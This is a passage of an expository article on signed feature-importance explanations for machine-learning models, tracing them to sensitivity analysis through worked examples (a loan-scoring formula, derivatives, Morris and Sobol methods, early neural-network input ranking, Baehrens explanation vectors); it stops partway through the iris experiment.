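# Signed feature-importance explanations and their roots in sensitivity analysis

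## What a signed feature-importance vector says

A signed feature-importance vector explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs a positive or negative number. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes, the vector might hold +0.3 for blood glucose and −0.1 for age. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such explanations as popular among practitioners and traces many of the procedures that produce them to sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds when its inputs change.

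A model here is a function fitted to data. It takes a row of numbers called features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel, and returns an output, which is its prediction for that row. When a model chooses among classes, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) follows the usual practice of treating the score for one class as the output, so there is always a single number to explain.

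Write the model as f and an input with N features as x = (x1, …, xN). An explainer E is a procedure that takes both and returns N signed numbers:

E(f, x) = (e1, …, eN)

LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients all fit this description. They are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained model without changing it. They are also local, meaning each vector concerns one prediction. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses "global" for explanations that identify the features that matter across all samples.

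Rawal and colleagues define each number in the vector as the signed "contribution or importance" of its feature. That wording could mean either of two different quantities, which can have opposite signs for the same feature and prediction.

### Two meanings of a sign

A linear model is the easiest place to see this. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with an invented formula, much simpler than a real one:

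score = 500 + 2·(income in thousands of dollars) + 6·(years of credit history) − 30·(missed payments)

The lender turns down anyone who scores below 600. One applicant earns $40,000, has five years of credit history and has missed one payment. The applicant's score is 500 + 80 + 30 − 30 = 580, so the lender refuses the loan.

The weights (+2, +6, −30) are one candidate for the explanation. Each weight is a slope, the number of points the score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The plus sign on income means that a higher income would have raised the score.

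In the other possible definition, a feature's contribution is relative to a reference, such as the average applicant. The contribution is then this applicant's value minus the average, multiplied by the feature's weight.

| Feature | Weight (slope) | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +2 | 40 | 55 | −30 |
| Years of credit history | +6 | 5 | 9 | −24 |
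| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 1.5 | +15 |

Income has a positive weight but a negative contribution, because more income raises the score and this applicant's income is below average. The score is 30 points lower than it would be with an average income. Missed payments have a negative weight, with each one lowering the score by 30 points. Their contribution is positive because the applicant has missed fewer than average, which makes the score 15 points higher than it would be with the average number.

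The formula in the last column is older than machine-learning explanation. *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (2021) calls it "situational importance" and credits it to Achen (1982). It also appears in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, which warns against the most common misreading, that a positive contribution means increasing the feature would increase the prediction. The applicant above has +15 for missed payments, but another missed payment would lower the prediction.

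Mamalakis and colleagues point out that a slope is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output alone. If the lender starts recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the slope drops from 2 to 0.002, but the contribution stays at −30 points. The sizes of slopes are also hard to compare across features because their units differ, as with two points per thousand dollars and six points per year.

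Ranking features by slope instead of contribution can change which one comes first, even when the signs agree. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They model an investor's capital after ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The second investment's slope is almost ten times the first's. But if the investor puts 50,000 into the first and 2,000 into the second, the first contributes 52,500 to the final capital and the second contributes 20,000. Both rankings are correct. The slopes are useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, and the contributions show how much of the final capital came from each investment.

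The original papers define "local" and "global" differently. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls a weight in a linear model a global attribution, because it is the same for every input, and calls the weight times the feature's value a local attribution. Ancona and colleagues call the weight itself a local attribution, because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and use "global" for effects measured against a baseline. Below, "local" means only "about one prediction".

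In a linear model each feature has a single slope, but in a curved model the slope depends on the input. For example, x² falls as x rises towards zero and rises afterwards, so x matters a great deal but has no overall direction. *φ-Table* (2025), which proposes a way of summarising SHAP values over a whole dataset, notes that in real models nonlinear effects, thresholds, interactions between features and correlated proxies can all give a feature high importance without a stable sign.

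Both kinds of sign describe only the model. The +2 on income is a fact about the lender's formula, and does not show that a pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay or leave the other features unchanged. Sarpong and Commey warn that most of these methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal interpretation needs assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state.

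### Baselines and completeness

A contribution, unlike a slope, is measured against a point of comparison. A single input used for this purpose, such as the average applicant, is called a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: an input of all zeros, the mean of the data, a random draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image. A set of reference inputs used instead is called a background distribution, and contributions are then measured against the model's average output over that set.

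For a linear model, the contributions are the same whether the background is the average applicant or the full set of applicants. For other models, they may differ. For example, if the model is x² and the background is the two inputs −1 and 1, the average output is 1, but the average input is 0, where the output is 0.

The choice matters a great deal, and American credit law offers a practical example. A lender that refuses an applicant must disclose the principal reasons. For lenders that use scoring systems, the official commentary in *Comment for 1002.9*, from the CFPB (the US consumer-finance regulator), describes two acceptable ways to pick those reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

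Under the first method, the refused applicant's main reason is income, at −30, followed by credit history, at −24. Suppose the applicants who barely passed earn 36 thousand on average, with ten years of history and one missed payment, for a score of 602. Compared with them, the applicant's income contributes 2 × (40 − 36) = +8, credit history contributes −30 and missed payments contribute nothing. Income has changed from the main reason for refusal to a point in the applicant's favour, even though the formula, the applicant and the score of 580 are the same.

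An all-zero baseline gives another answer, because each feature's contribution is then its weight times its value, which for income is +80. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* calls this product exactly the contribution a feature makes to a linear model's prediction. The arithmetic is right, but the baseline compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and no credit history, and few people asking why a bank refused them have that comparison in mind.

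The contributions in the table add up: −30 − 24 + 15 = −39, and 580 is 39 points below the average applicant's 619. This property is completeness:

e1 + … + eN = f(x) − f(baseline)

When an explanation uses a background distribution instead of a single baseline, the feature contributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that distribution. This property is called "efficiency" in game theory and "summation to delta" or "local accuracy" elsewhere. In an example from *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, while the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the storey nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000, which add up to the difference of −€10,000.

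Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. For the refused applicant, (−39, 0, 0) would satisfy it just as well as (−30, −24, +15). In a linear model nobody would propose the first vector, because each feature has its own term in the formula and clearly gets the credit for that term. When features multiply each other, there may be several reasonable ways to divide the same total.

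Whether the reference is an input or an output also matters. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between slope and contribution with the function sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the input (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slopes are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. They define each feature's contribution as the value of its own term, which gives 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. These contributions are relative to an output of zero. If they had instead used the input (0, 0) as the baseline, both contributions would have been zero, because that is also the input being explained.

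### How to read a force plot

Users often see contributions as a picture. For images, this is usually a heatmap in which red marks the pixels that raise the output and blue marks those that lower it. For tabular data, a common picture is the force plot, which the SHAP software draws.

A force plot has one horizontal axis, which shows the model's output. The plot marks the base value, which for SHAP is the average prediction, and the prediction being explained. Each feature is a bar whose length shows the size of its contribution. According to the software documentation on RDocumentation, red bars represent features that raise the prediction and blue bars represent those that lower it. The red bars lie end to end on the left and the blue bars on the right, meeting at the predicted value. *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* shows a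 force plot for a single patient, with the features that point towards death on the left of the predicted value and those that point towards survival on the right.

For the refused applicant, compared with all applicants, the red and blue bars would meet at the prediction, 580. The red bar, for missed payments, would run from 565 to 580, and the blue bars, for income and credit history, would run from 580 to 634. The blue bars would be 39 points longer in total than the red bar, which is how far the prediction is below the base value of 619.

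According to SHAP's documentation, the plot by default omits the name of any feature whose contribution is less than 5 per cent of the total of all contributions, ignoring signs, so an unlabelled feature may still have an effect. According to the same documentation, the bars for classifiers often measure log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, even when the tick marks show probabilities. Bars of equal length then stand for unequal changes in probability. For example, adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 73 per cent, but raises 95 per cent only to about 98 per cent.

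A force plot also assumes completeness, meaning that the signed bars sum to the difference between the base value and the prediction. Slopes drawn the same way would have mixed units and need not sum to that difference. Rawal and colleagues use force plots to compare four explainers on one diabetes prediction, and body mass index has a negative bar under SHAP and a positive one under Integrated Gradients.

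### The example model

A linear formula is too well behaved to separate most explainers, so the sections that follow apply each of them to a slightly harder case:

f(x1, x2) = 4·x1 − x1² + x1·x2²

The input to explain is (3, 1), where the output is 12 − 9 + 3 = 6. Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0), where the output is 0.

Two terms in this function complicate attribution. Because of the −x1² term, increasing x1 can raise or lower the output. With x2 at 0, the output is 3 when x1 is 1, 4 when x1 is 2, and 0 when x1 is 4. Because of the last term, x1·x2², the effect of x2 depends on x1. Moving x2 from 0 to 1 adds nothing when x1 is 0, adds 1 when x1 is 1, and adds 2 when x1 is 2. An explainer that satisfies completeness from this baseline must divide exactly 6 units between the two features, including some split of the last term.

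## Before 2010: sensitivity analysis of computer models

Sensitivity analysis developed around simulations, computer programs that calculate the course of a chemical reaction, the height of a river or the path of a storm from a list of input values. Some of those values are carefully measured and others are rough guesses. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, use a small flood model to compare methods. It takes eight inputs, including the river's flow rate, the roughness of its bed and the height of a dyke, and returns the gap between the water and the top of the flood defences. If most of the uncertainty in that gap comes from the flow rate, an engineer should measure it better. If the river's width hardly affects the gap, the engineer can fix it at a typical value. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity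 Analyses Are False*, call these goals factor prioritisation and factor fixing.

Trying every combination of inputs is impractical for all but the smallest models. Ten inputs with five possible values each make almost ten million combinations, which would take 16 weeks to run at one second each, and many simulations need hours for a single run. Researchers have therefore spent much of the field's history looking for methods that need fewer runs.

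In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest that the field began in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio, a measure of how strongly two variables are linked when their relationship is not a straight line. They also count Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s as a milestone. The oldest approach for computer models is local sensitivity analysis, which examines small changes around one chosen set of input values, the nominal point. Global sensitivity analysis, which Iooss and Lemaître date from the late 1980s, covers the whole range over which the inputs could vary. For the example model below, the nominal point is the input to explain, (3, 1).

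### Derivatives and adjoint models

The basic local measure is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xi, the slope of the output in the direction of one input while the others stay fixed. At (3, 1) the example model has

∂f/∂x1 = 4 − 2·x1 + x2² = −1

∂f/∂x2 = 2·x1·x2 = 6

so a tiny increase in x1 lowers the output and a tiny increase in x2 raises it.

A chemist may need to compare a temperature with a reaction rate, whose slopes have different units. Multiplying each slope by xi/f removes the units:

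normalised sensitivity of xi = (xi / f)·(∂f/∂xi)

This gives (3/6)·(−1) = −0.5 for x1 and (1/6)·6 = 1 for x2. A one per cent rise in x1 lowers the output by about half a per cent, and a one per cent rise in x2 raises it by about one per cent. The normalised form is undefined where the output is zero, and it gives no importance to an input whose value is zero, however steep the slope.

Few simulations have a formula that anyone can differentiate by hand. The simple alternative is to run the model once at the nominal point, then once more for each input, with that input changed slightly. This takes N + 1 runs for N inputs, which is far too slow for a weather model, because it has separate inputs for wind, temperature and moisture at every grid point.

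Meteorologists solved the problem with adjoint models, which obtain the derivatives of one output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, explains the method with the chain rule of elementary calculus. A simulation is a long sequence of simple steps. If one step turns the values a into the values b, then

∂f/∂aj = Σk (∂f/∂bk)·(∂bk/∂aj)

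Applying this rule to each step in reverse order, starting from the output, gives the derivatives for the original inputs. The steps of the example model are p = x1², q = x2², r = x1·q and f = 4·x1 − p + r, and the forward run at (3, 1) gives p = 9, q = 1, r = 3 and f = 6. Going backwards, the derivative of f is 1 for r and −1 for p. Since r changes at a rate of x1 = 3 per unit of q, the derivative for q is 3. Since q changes at a rate of 2·x2 = 2 per unit of x2, the derivative for x2 is 3 × 2 = 6. The input x1 affects f directly (4), through p (−1 × 6 = −6) and through r (1 × 1 = 1), so its derivative is the sum of these, −1.

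The computation needed for the adjoint method hardly grows with the number of inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, report that finding all the derivatives takes at most four to six times as much computation as one ordinary run. *Physical interpretation of the adjoint functions for sensitivity analysis of atmospheric models* describes an early test on an atmospheric model, in which the adjoint's sensitivities agreed with direct recalculation to three significant figures. Training a neural network uses the same backward calculation, called backpropagation.

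However, a derivative is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Errico notes that forecasters usually care about changes as large as the uncertainty in their measurements, and that the more nonlinear the model is, the smaller the changes a derivative can reliably predict. In the example, the slope of −1 implies that lowering x1 from 3 to 2 will raise the output by 1, but the output stays at 6.

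### Changing one input at a time

Instead of relying on slopes, a modeller can make changes of a realistic size and rerun the model. The one-at-a-time design moves a single input away from the nominal point, records the change in the output, puts the input back and goes on to the next:

change for xi = f(x with xi + δ) − f(x)

This takes N + 1 runs, or 2N + 1 with a step in each direction. From (3, 1), raising x1 by one gives f(4, 1) = 4 and raising x2 by one gives f(3, 2) = 15, so the changes are (−2, 9). These have the same signs as the derivatives but different sizes. Lowering x1 by one changes the output by 0, and lowering x2 by one changes it by −3. A modeller who tried only downward steps would conclude that x1 has no effect.

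If x1 and x2 both rise by one, the output goes to f(4, 2) = 16, an increase of 10. The separate changes add up to −2 + 9 = 7. The other 3 units are an interaction, an effect that occurs only when both inputs change together. An interaction can also change the sign of an input's effect. Raising x1 from 3 to 4 lowers the output by 2 when x2 is 1, but raises it by 1 when x2 is 2.

One-at-a-time designs cannot detect interactions, and specialists in sensitivity analysis have criticised them severely for it. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) added a geometric argument, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. If the ranges of three inputs form a cube with the nominal point at its centre, steps along one axis at a time can reach the faces of the cube but never its corners. All the points they reach lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and this sphere fills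 about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills less than 0.25 per cent of the equivalent cube, and the design leaves the rest unexplored.

That percentage can overstate the problem. Any practical number of runs leaves most of a ten-dimensional cube empty, and if the inputs' effects add together, each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But a modeller rarely knows in advance that the effects are additive. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7 per cent of them, yet about a third of the papers used one-at-a-time methods.

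Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the habit of varying one input at a time. If only one input changes, it must have caused any change in the output. Modellers also trust their nominal point and dislike moving far from it, and changing many inputs together is more likely to crash the program. Exploring all the inputs honestly may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of outputs. For example, a cost-benefit study might show that the project could make a large profit or a large loss.

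The values (−2, 9) correctly show how one prediction changes when one feature changes, but they are a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Regression on sampled runs

In the 1980s, as computing became cheaper, researchers began to draw all the inputs at random from their ranges and run the model on each draw. They could then fit a linear formula to the results by least squares:

f(x) ≈ b0 + b1·x1 + … + bN·xN

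The sign of each fitted slope bi gives the direction of the input's effect over the sample as a whole. To compare inputs with different units, analysts use the standardised regression coefficient, which is bi multiplied by the standard deviation of xi and divided by the standard deviation of the output. When the inputs are independent and the model is close to linear, the square of this coefficient is the share of the output's variance that comes from xi. The fit needs at least N + 1 runs, and in practice many more, because the slopes vary from one random sample to another.

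Suppose x1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and x2 anywhere between 0 and 2. With a very large sample, the fitted slopes for the example model are (4/3, 4). The slope for x1 is now positive, although its derivative at (3, 1) is −1. Both are correct. The derivative 4 − 2·x1 + x2² is positive over two thirds of the rectangle of possible inputs, and (3, 1) is in the remaining third.

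The result depends on the range of inputs as well as the method. If x1 varies only between 2 and 4, its fitted slope is −2/3. LIME, a much later explanation method, fits a linear model to altered versions of the input being explained, so it also requires choosing a range.

A fitted line can also hide an important input. On the original ranges, the line accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance in the example model's output, and the rest comes from curvature and the interaction. Iooss and Lemaître found a starker case when they used the flood model to calculate the total cost of the dyke. From 100 runs, the squared standardised coefficient for the dyke's height was 0.00, even though another test, Morris's method, had shown that height strongly affects cost. In the cost formula, a higher dyke costs more to build once it is above eight metres, but it also reduces the costs of flooding and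 maintenance. These opposing effects make the best-fitting straight line nearly flat.

The fit explained 98 per cent of the variance in the height of the water but only 70 per cent of the variance in cost, which was a warning sign. Replacing every value with its rank helps when a relationship is curved but always goes in one direction. Here it raised the dyke's figure only to 0.06.

### Morris's elementary effects

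The statistician Max Morris kept the simplicity of one-at-a-time changes but repeated them from many starting points. His 1991 paper, *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, addresses models with many inputs and makes no assumption that only a few of them matter or that the output always moves in one direction. The basic quantity is the elementary effect, the change in the output per unit of change in one input:

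EEi(x) = [f(x with xi + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

As Δ shrinks to zero, the elementary effect becomes the partial derivative. Morris used large steps on a grid. The method starts at a random grid point and changes one input at a time, keeping the earlier changes, until every input has changed once. Such a path takes N + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. With r random paths, the method takes r·(N + 1) runs. Values of r between 4 and 10 are common.

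The analyst then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects, usually written μ and σ. A large mean shows a strong overall influence. A large standard deviation shows that the effect depends on where the step starts, because of curvature, interactions or both. The method cannot separate curvature from interactions.

The mean keeps the sign of each effect, and that can make it misleading. Hold x2 at 0 in the example model and let x1 go from 0 to 4 in steps of one. The output is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the elementary effects are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Their mean is exactly zero, although x1 is the only thing moving the output. Campolongo and colleagues proposed the standard remedy in 2007, which is to average the absolute values instead:

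μi* = average of |EEi|

In this case μ* is 2. μ* does not indicate the direction of the effect, but analysts can also report μ without running the model again. If μ* is larger than the absolute value of μ, the input's effect changes sign somewhere in the sample.

With steps of one over the whole grid of whole-number inputs, the example model has μ = (5/3, 4) and μ* = (8/3, 4). The two measures are equal for x2 because increasing x2 never lowers the output, but they differ for x1 because increasing x1 sometimes does. Morris's method normally rescales each input's range to run from 0 to 1, which multiplies the effects of x1 by 4 and those of x2 by 2. This changes μ* to about (10.7, 8), so x1 now ranks above x2. The ranking therefore depends on whether the inputs are compared per unit or across their full ranges.

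Iooss and Lemaître used five paths, or 45 runs, on the flood model and found that three of the eight inputs, including the river's width, had no influence on the water level or the cost. They fixed those three and studied the other five with methods that need more computation. Morris's method is mainly used for this kind of screening.

### Sobol's shares of variance

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol started from the spread of the output. If all the inputs vary over their ranges, the output varies too, and its variance measures by how much. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of that variance that comes from the input alone:

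Si = Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f)

Here E[f | xi] is the average output for a given value of xi when all the other inputs vary. Saltelli and colleagues interpret the index as the fraction by which fixing xi would reduce the output's variance, on average.

The indices rest on a way of splitting a function into parts, known as the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance"). The idea goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. For two independent inputs it is

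f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

The constant f0 is the average output. The function f1 is the average output for each value of x1, minus f0, and f2 is the same for x2. The interaction, f12, is what remains after subtracting f0, f1 and f2 from f. Every part except f0 averages to zero, and no two parts are correlated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

For the example model, with the same ranges as before, the parts are:

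f0 = 16/3

f1 = (16/3)·x1 − x1² − 16/3

f2 = 2·x2² − 8/3

f12 = (x1 − 2)·(x2² − 4/3)

The variances of the last three are about 3.79, 5.69 and 1.90, which add up to 11.38. Dividing by that total gives first-order indices of 1/3 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, and an interaction index of 1/6.

A model with N inputs has 2^N − 1 such indices, more than a thousand when N is 10. In 1996, Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli therefore introduced the total index, which adds an input's own share to the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. In the example, the total indices are 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 for x1 and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for x2. They sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Shapley effects, a later measure, instead divide each interaction's share among the inputs involved.

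There is another way to write the total index that brings it close to a one-at-a-time design:

total index of xi = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2·Var(f))

Here x is a random input and x′ is a copy of it with a newly drawn value for xi. Each pair of runs differs only in xi, but the starting points cover the whole input space, so the index captures interactions. Squaring the difference removes its sign.

Sobol indices don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Multiplying the example model by −1 would change the sign of every derivative, regression slope and mean elementary effect but leave the Sobol indices unchanged. The functions used to compute the indices keep some of this information. In the example, f1 rises until x1 reaches 8/3 and then falls, so the average effect of x1 turns from positive to negative shortly before the explained value of 3. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues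 (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that machine-learning researchers later redeveloped this approach as the partial dependence plot, a graph of the average prediction against one feature.

Scholbeck and colleagues also identify a difficulty in applying these methods to machine learning. The decomposition above assumes independent inputs. When inputs depend on each other, it may no longer be unique, and the variances no longer simply add up. Analysts can often run a physical simulation at any combination of inputs and expect meaningful results, but a machine learning model may have had little or no training data for many combinations, so its outputs there may not reflect anything real.

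### The cost in model runs

The table shows each method's results for the example model and the number of runs it would need for a model with ten inputs.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Formula for runs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, by small steps | −1 | 6 | N + 1 | 11 |
| Derivative, by adjoint | −1 | 6 | cost of up to 4–6 runs | up to 4–6 |
| One-at-a-time step of +1 | −2 | 9 | N + 1 | 11 |
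| Regression slope | 4/3 | 4 | at least N + 1 | at least 11 |
| Morris's μ | 5/3 | 4 | r·(N + 1), r from 4 to 10 | 44–110 |
| Morris's μ* | 8/3 | 4 | the same runs | 44–110 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1/3 | 1/2 | r·(N + 2), r often 1,000 or more | 12,000 if r is 1,000 |
| Total Sobol index | 1/2 | 2/3 | the same runs | 12,000 if r is 1,000 |

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) gives a formula for roughly how many model runs Sobol indices usually require. It looks almost the same as the formula for Morris's method, but r here counts random samples, and estimating variance takes a great many of them. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating the index of a single input to within 10 per cent can take 10,000 runs. In the early 1970s, chemists had found one way to reduce the number of runs, the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST). It makes each input oscillate at its own frequency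 from run to run, then measures how strongly each frequency appears in the output.

Derivatives offer a check that takes less computation. Kucherenko and Iooss describe a result that, for inputs ranging uniformly from 0 to 1, the total index of xi can be no larger than the average of (∂f/∂xi)² divided by π²·Var(f). A bound close to zero proves that the input is unimportant, while a high one leaves its importance largely unknown. For the example model, after rescaling, the bounds are about 1.22 and 1.01, which add no information because a share of variance can't exceed 1.

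The other common way to reduce the number of runs is to use an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the real model. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested sensitivity analysis methods on a ten-input model of the strength of materials. They treated the results of FAST with two million runs as correct. With 1,000 runs FAST was unreliable, but an emulator built from 1,000 runs matched the two-million-run results. One input accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance by itself, and two others for about 10 and 5 per cent. Morris's method identified the same three inputs with 44 runs, though it did not measure the share of the variance each one explained.

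## 1990s to 2017: gradients and occlusion as explanations of one prediction

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed curve, its activation function, to the sum. The network is therefore a formula that a computer can differentiate exactly. Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trace the sensitivity analysis of learning systems to the 1960s, when researchers first studied how disturbing the inputs or weights led to misclassification. By the 1990s, researchers often used sensitivity analysis to find inputs that a network did not need.

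### Ranking a network's inputs

In 1994 Jacek Zurada and colleagues proposed using derivatives to find redundant inputs, so they could delete those inputs and train a smaller network. Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) used the older field's name in their title, *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*. The method calculates ∂f/∂xi for every example in a dataset and combines the results. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, average the slopes, so positive and negative slopes can cancel out, as they can in Morris's μ. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) averages the squared slopes, which, like μ*, loses the direction of each effect.

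Other researchers calculated importance from the weights alone. An invented network with two inputs and two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to compare the approaches:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

The activation function here, max(0, z), is the ReLU, which most image networks of the 2010s used. It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

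Garson's method, from 1991, ignores the signs of the weights. For each hidden unit, it computes each input's share of the total incoming weight, then averages these shares over the hidden units. The formula also includes the weight from the hidden unit to the output, but this weight cancels when there is a single output, and *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the simplified formula. Because of this cancellation, a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) favours a score that multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, keeping their signs, and adds up the products.

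| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Garson | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Olden | 0 | 2 |
| Derivative at (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Derivative at (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

At (1, 1) both hidden units are active and the formula reduces to 2·x2. Garson's method gives two thirds of the importance to x1, which has no effect there. Olden's score is right at that point but wrong at (0, 1), where the second unit is off and the formula becomes 2·x1 + x2. A score that uses only the weights is the same at both points. Pizarroso and colleagues prefer derivatives because these also depend on the activation functions and input values. They add that the inputs must first be on a common scale.

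In 2003 the ecologists Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using a network trained to predict the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They found derivatives the most useful because this method gave the most complete results. The profile method, which varies one input while holding the others at fixed values, came second. Weight-based scores and random disturbances of the inputs produced reasonable rankings but were unstable. The classical stepwise method, which adds or removes inputs one at a time and records the change in error, did worst.

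Nobody knew which features of the habitat mattered to the trout, so the comparison had no right answer to check against. Olden and colleagues made this objection a year later and repeated the comparison on simulated data whose relationships they had set themselves. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings of the inputs averaged 0.92 for the signed weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method was the worst, although ecologists used it most. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* is one of many later applications.

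The simulation also has a weakness, because it judges explanations against the data when an explainer is supposed to describe the network. If a network has learned a relationship wrongly, an accurate explanation of that network will score badly.

### From datasets to single predictions

All these scores rank inputs for a dataset as a whole. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* points out that an input with a large effect on a few examples but little effect on most will therefore receive a low importance. For example, a blood test for a rare disease might look almost irrelevant on average and still settle one patient's diagnosis.

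Researchers moved to explaining single cases in stages, and *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) reviews some of those stages. Féraud and Clérot (2002) grouped similar cases into clusters and measured, for each cluster, how a network's output changed when one input moved across a chosen interval. Lemaire and Féraud (2007) applied a similar procedure to one case at a time.

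Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko (2008) compared the model's prediction with the prediction it would make without knowing a feature. The literal way to do this is to retrain the model without that feature, which is slow. Their shortcut keeps the trained model and averages its predictions over the values the feature could have had, giving more weight to common values:

effect of xi = f(x) − average of f(x with xi replaced by each possible value)

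For classifiers they measured the gap as a difference in probability, in log-odds or in information.

Suppose again that x1 in the example model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and x2 anywhere from 0 to 2. With x2 fixed at 1, the average output over x1 is 14/3, so the effect of x1 is 6 − 14/3 = 4/3. With x1 fixed at 3, the average output over x2 is 7, so the effect of x2 is 6 − 7 = −1. The derivatives at the same input are −1 for x1 and 6 for x2, so each has the opposite sign to the corresponding effect. Raising x2 would increase the output, but the output at x2 = 1 is below the average over x2. Each effect is the contribution of one feature, measured against a background distribution.

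### Explanation vectors

Baehrens and colleagues took the other route and asked which small movement of the input would change the classification fastest. They started from an ideal classifier that always chooses the most probable class. If it puts the input x0 in class c, the explanation vector is the gradient (the list of partial derivatives) of the probability that c is wrong:

ζ(x0) = ∇P(Y ≠ c | X = x), evaluated at x = x0

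A positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely. For two-class models that output a probability p of the positive class, the paper uses a simpler definition, η(x0) = ∇p(x0), in which a positive entry means that increasing the feature raises p. When the model puts an input in the positive class, the two definitions give vectors with opposite signs, so users need to know which definition was used.

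Baehrens and colleagues call their vector "similar in spirit to sensitivity analysis". They contrast it with a classical use of sensitivity analysis in statistics, which removes a data point and measures how the fitted model changes. Their method instead keeps the model fixed and moves the data point.

Many classifiers output only a label, which has no gradient. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives a new case the most common label among the training cases closest to it, so its output jumps from one label to another with no slope in between. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth imitation called a Parzen window classifier. Every training point votes for the label that the original classifier gives it, and its vote has a weight k that falls with its distance from x along a bell curve of width σ:

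p̂(x) = (total weight of points not labelled c) / (total weight of all points)

They chose the σ at which the imitation disagreed least often with the original, and then differentiated. Their result can be rearranged as

∇p̂ = p̂·(1 − p̂)·(m_other − m_own) / σ²

where m_own is the weighted average position of the points labelled c and m_other is the same for the remaining points. The vector thus points from nearby members of the input's own class towards nearby members of the others. It shrinks to almost nothing deep inside a class, where p̂ is close to zero.

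The imitation uses only labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if they work differently inside. The explanations also depend on the window width σ. In one test, a narrow window gave zero vectors away from the class boundary, and a very wide one gave some vectors that pointed in the wrong direction.

### Flowers, digits and molecules

The first experiment used 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate one species, versicolor, from the other two, setosa and virginica. It misclassified four of 50 test flowers. Setosa and virginica formed one class, but their explanation vectors pointed in opposite directions because setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and virginica has larger ones. A single signed score for petal size, averaged over the class, would have combined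 these opposite effects.

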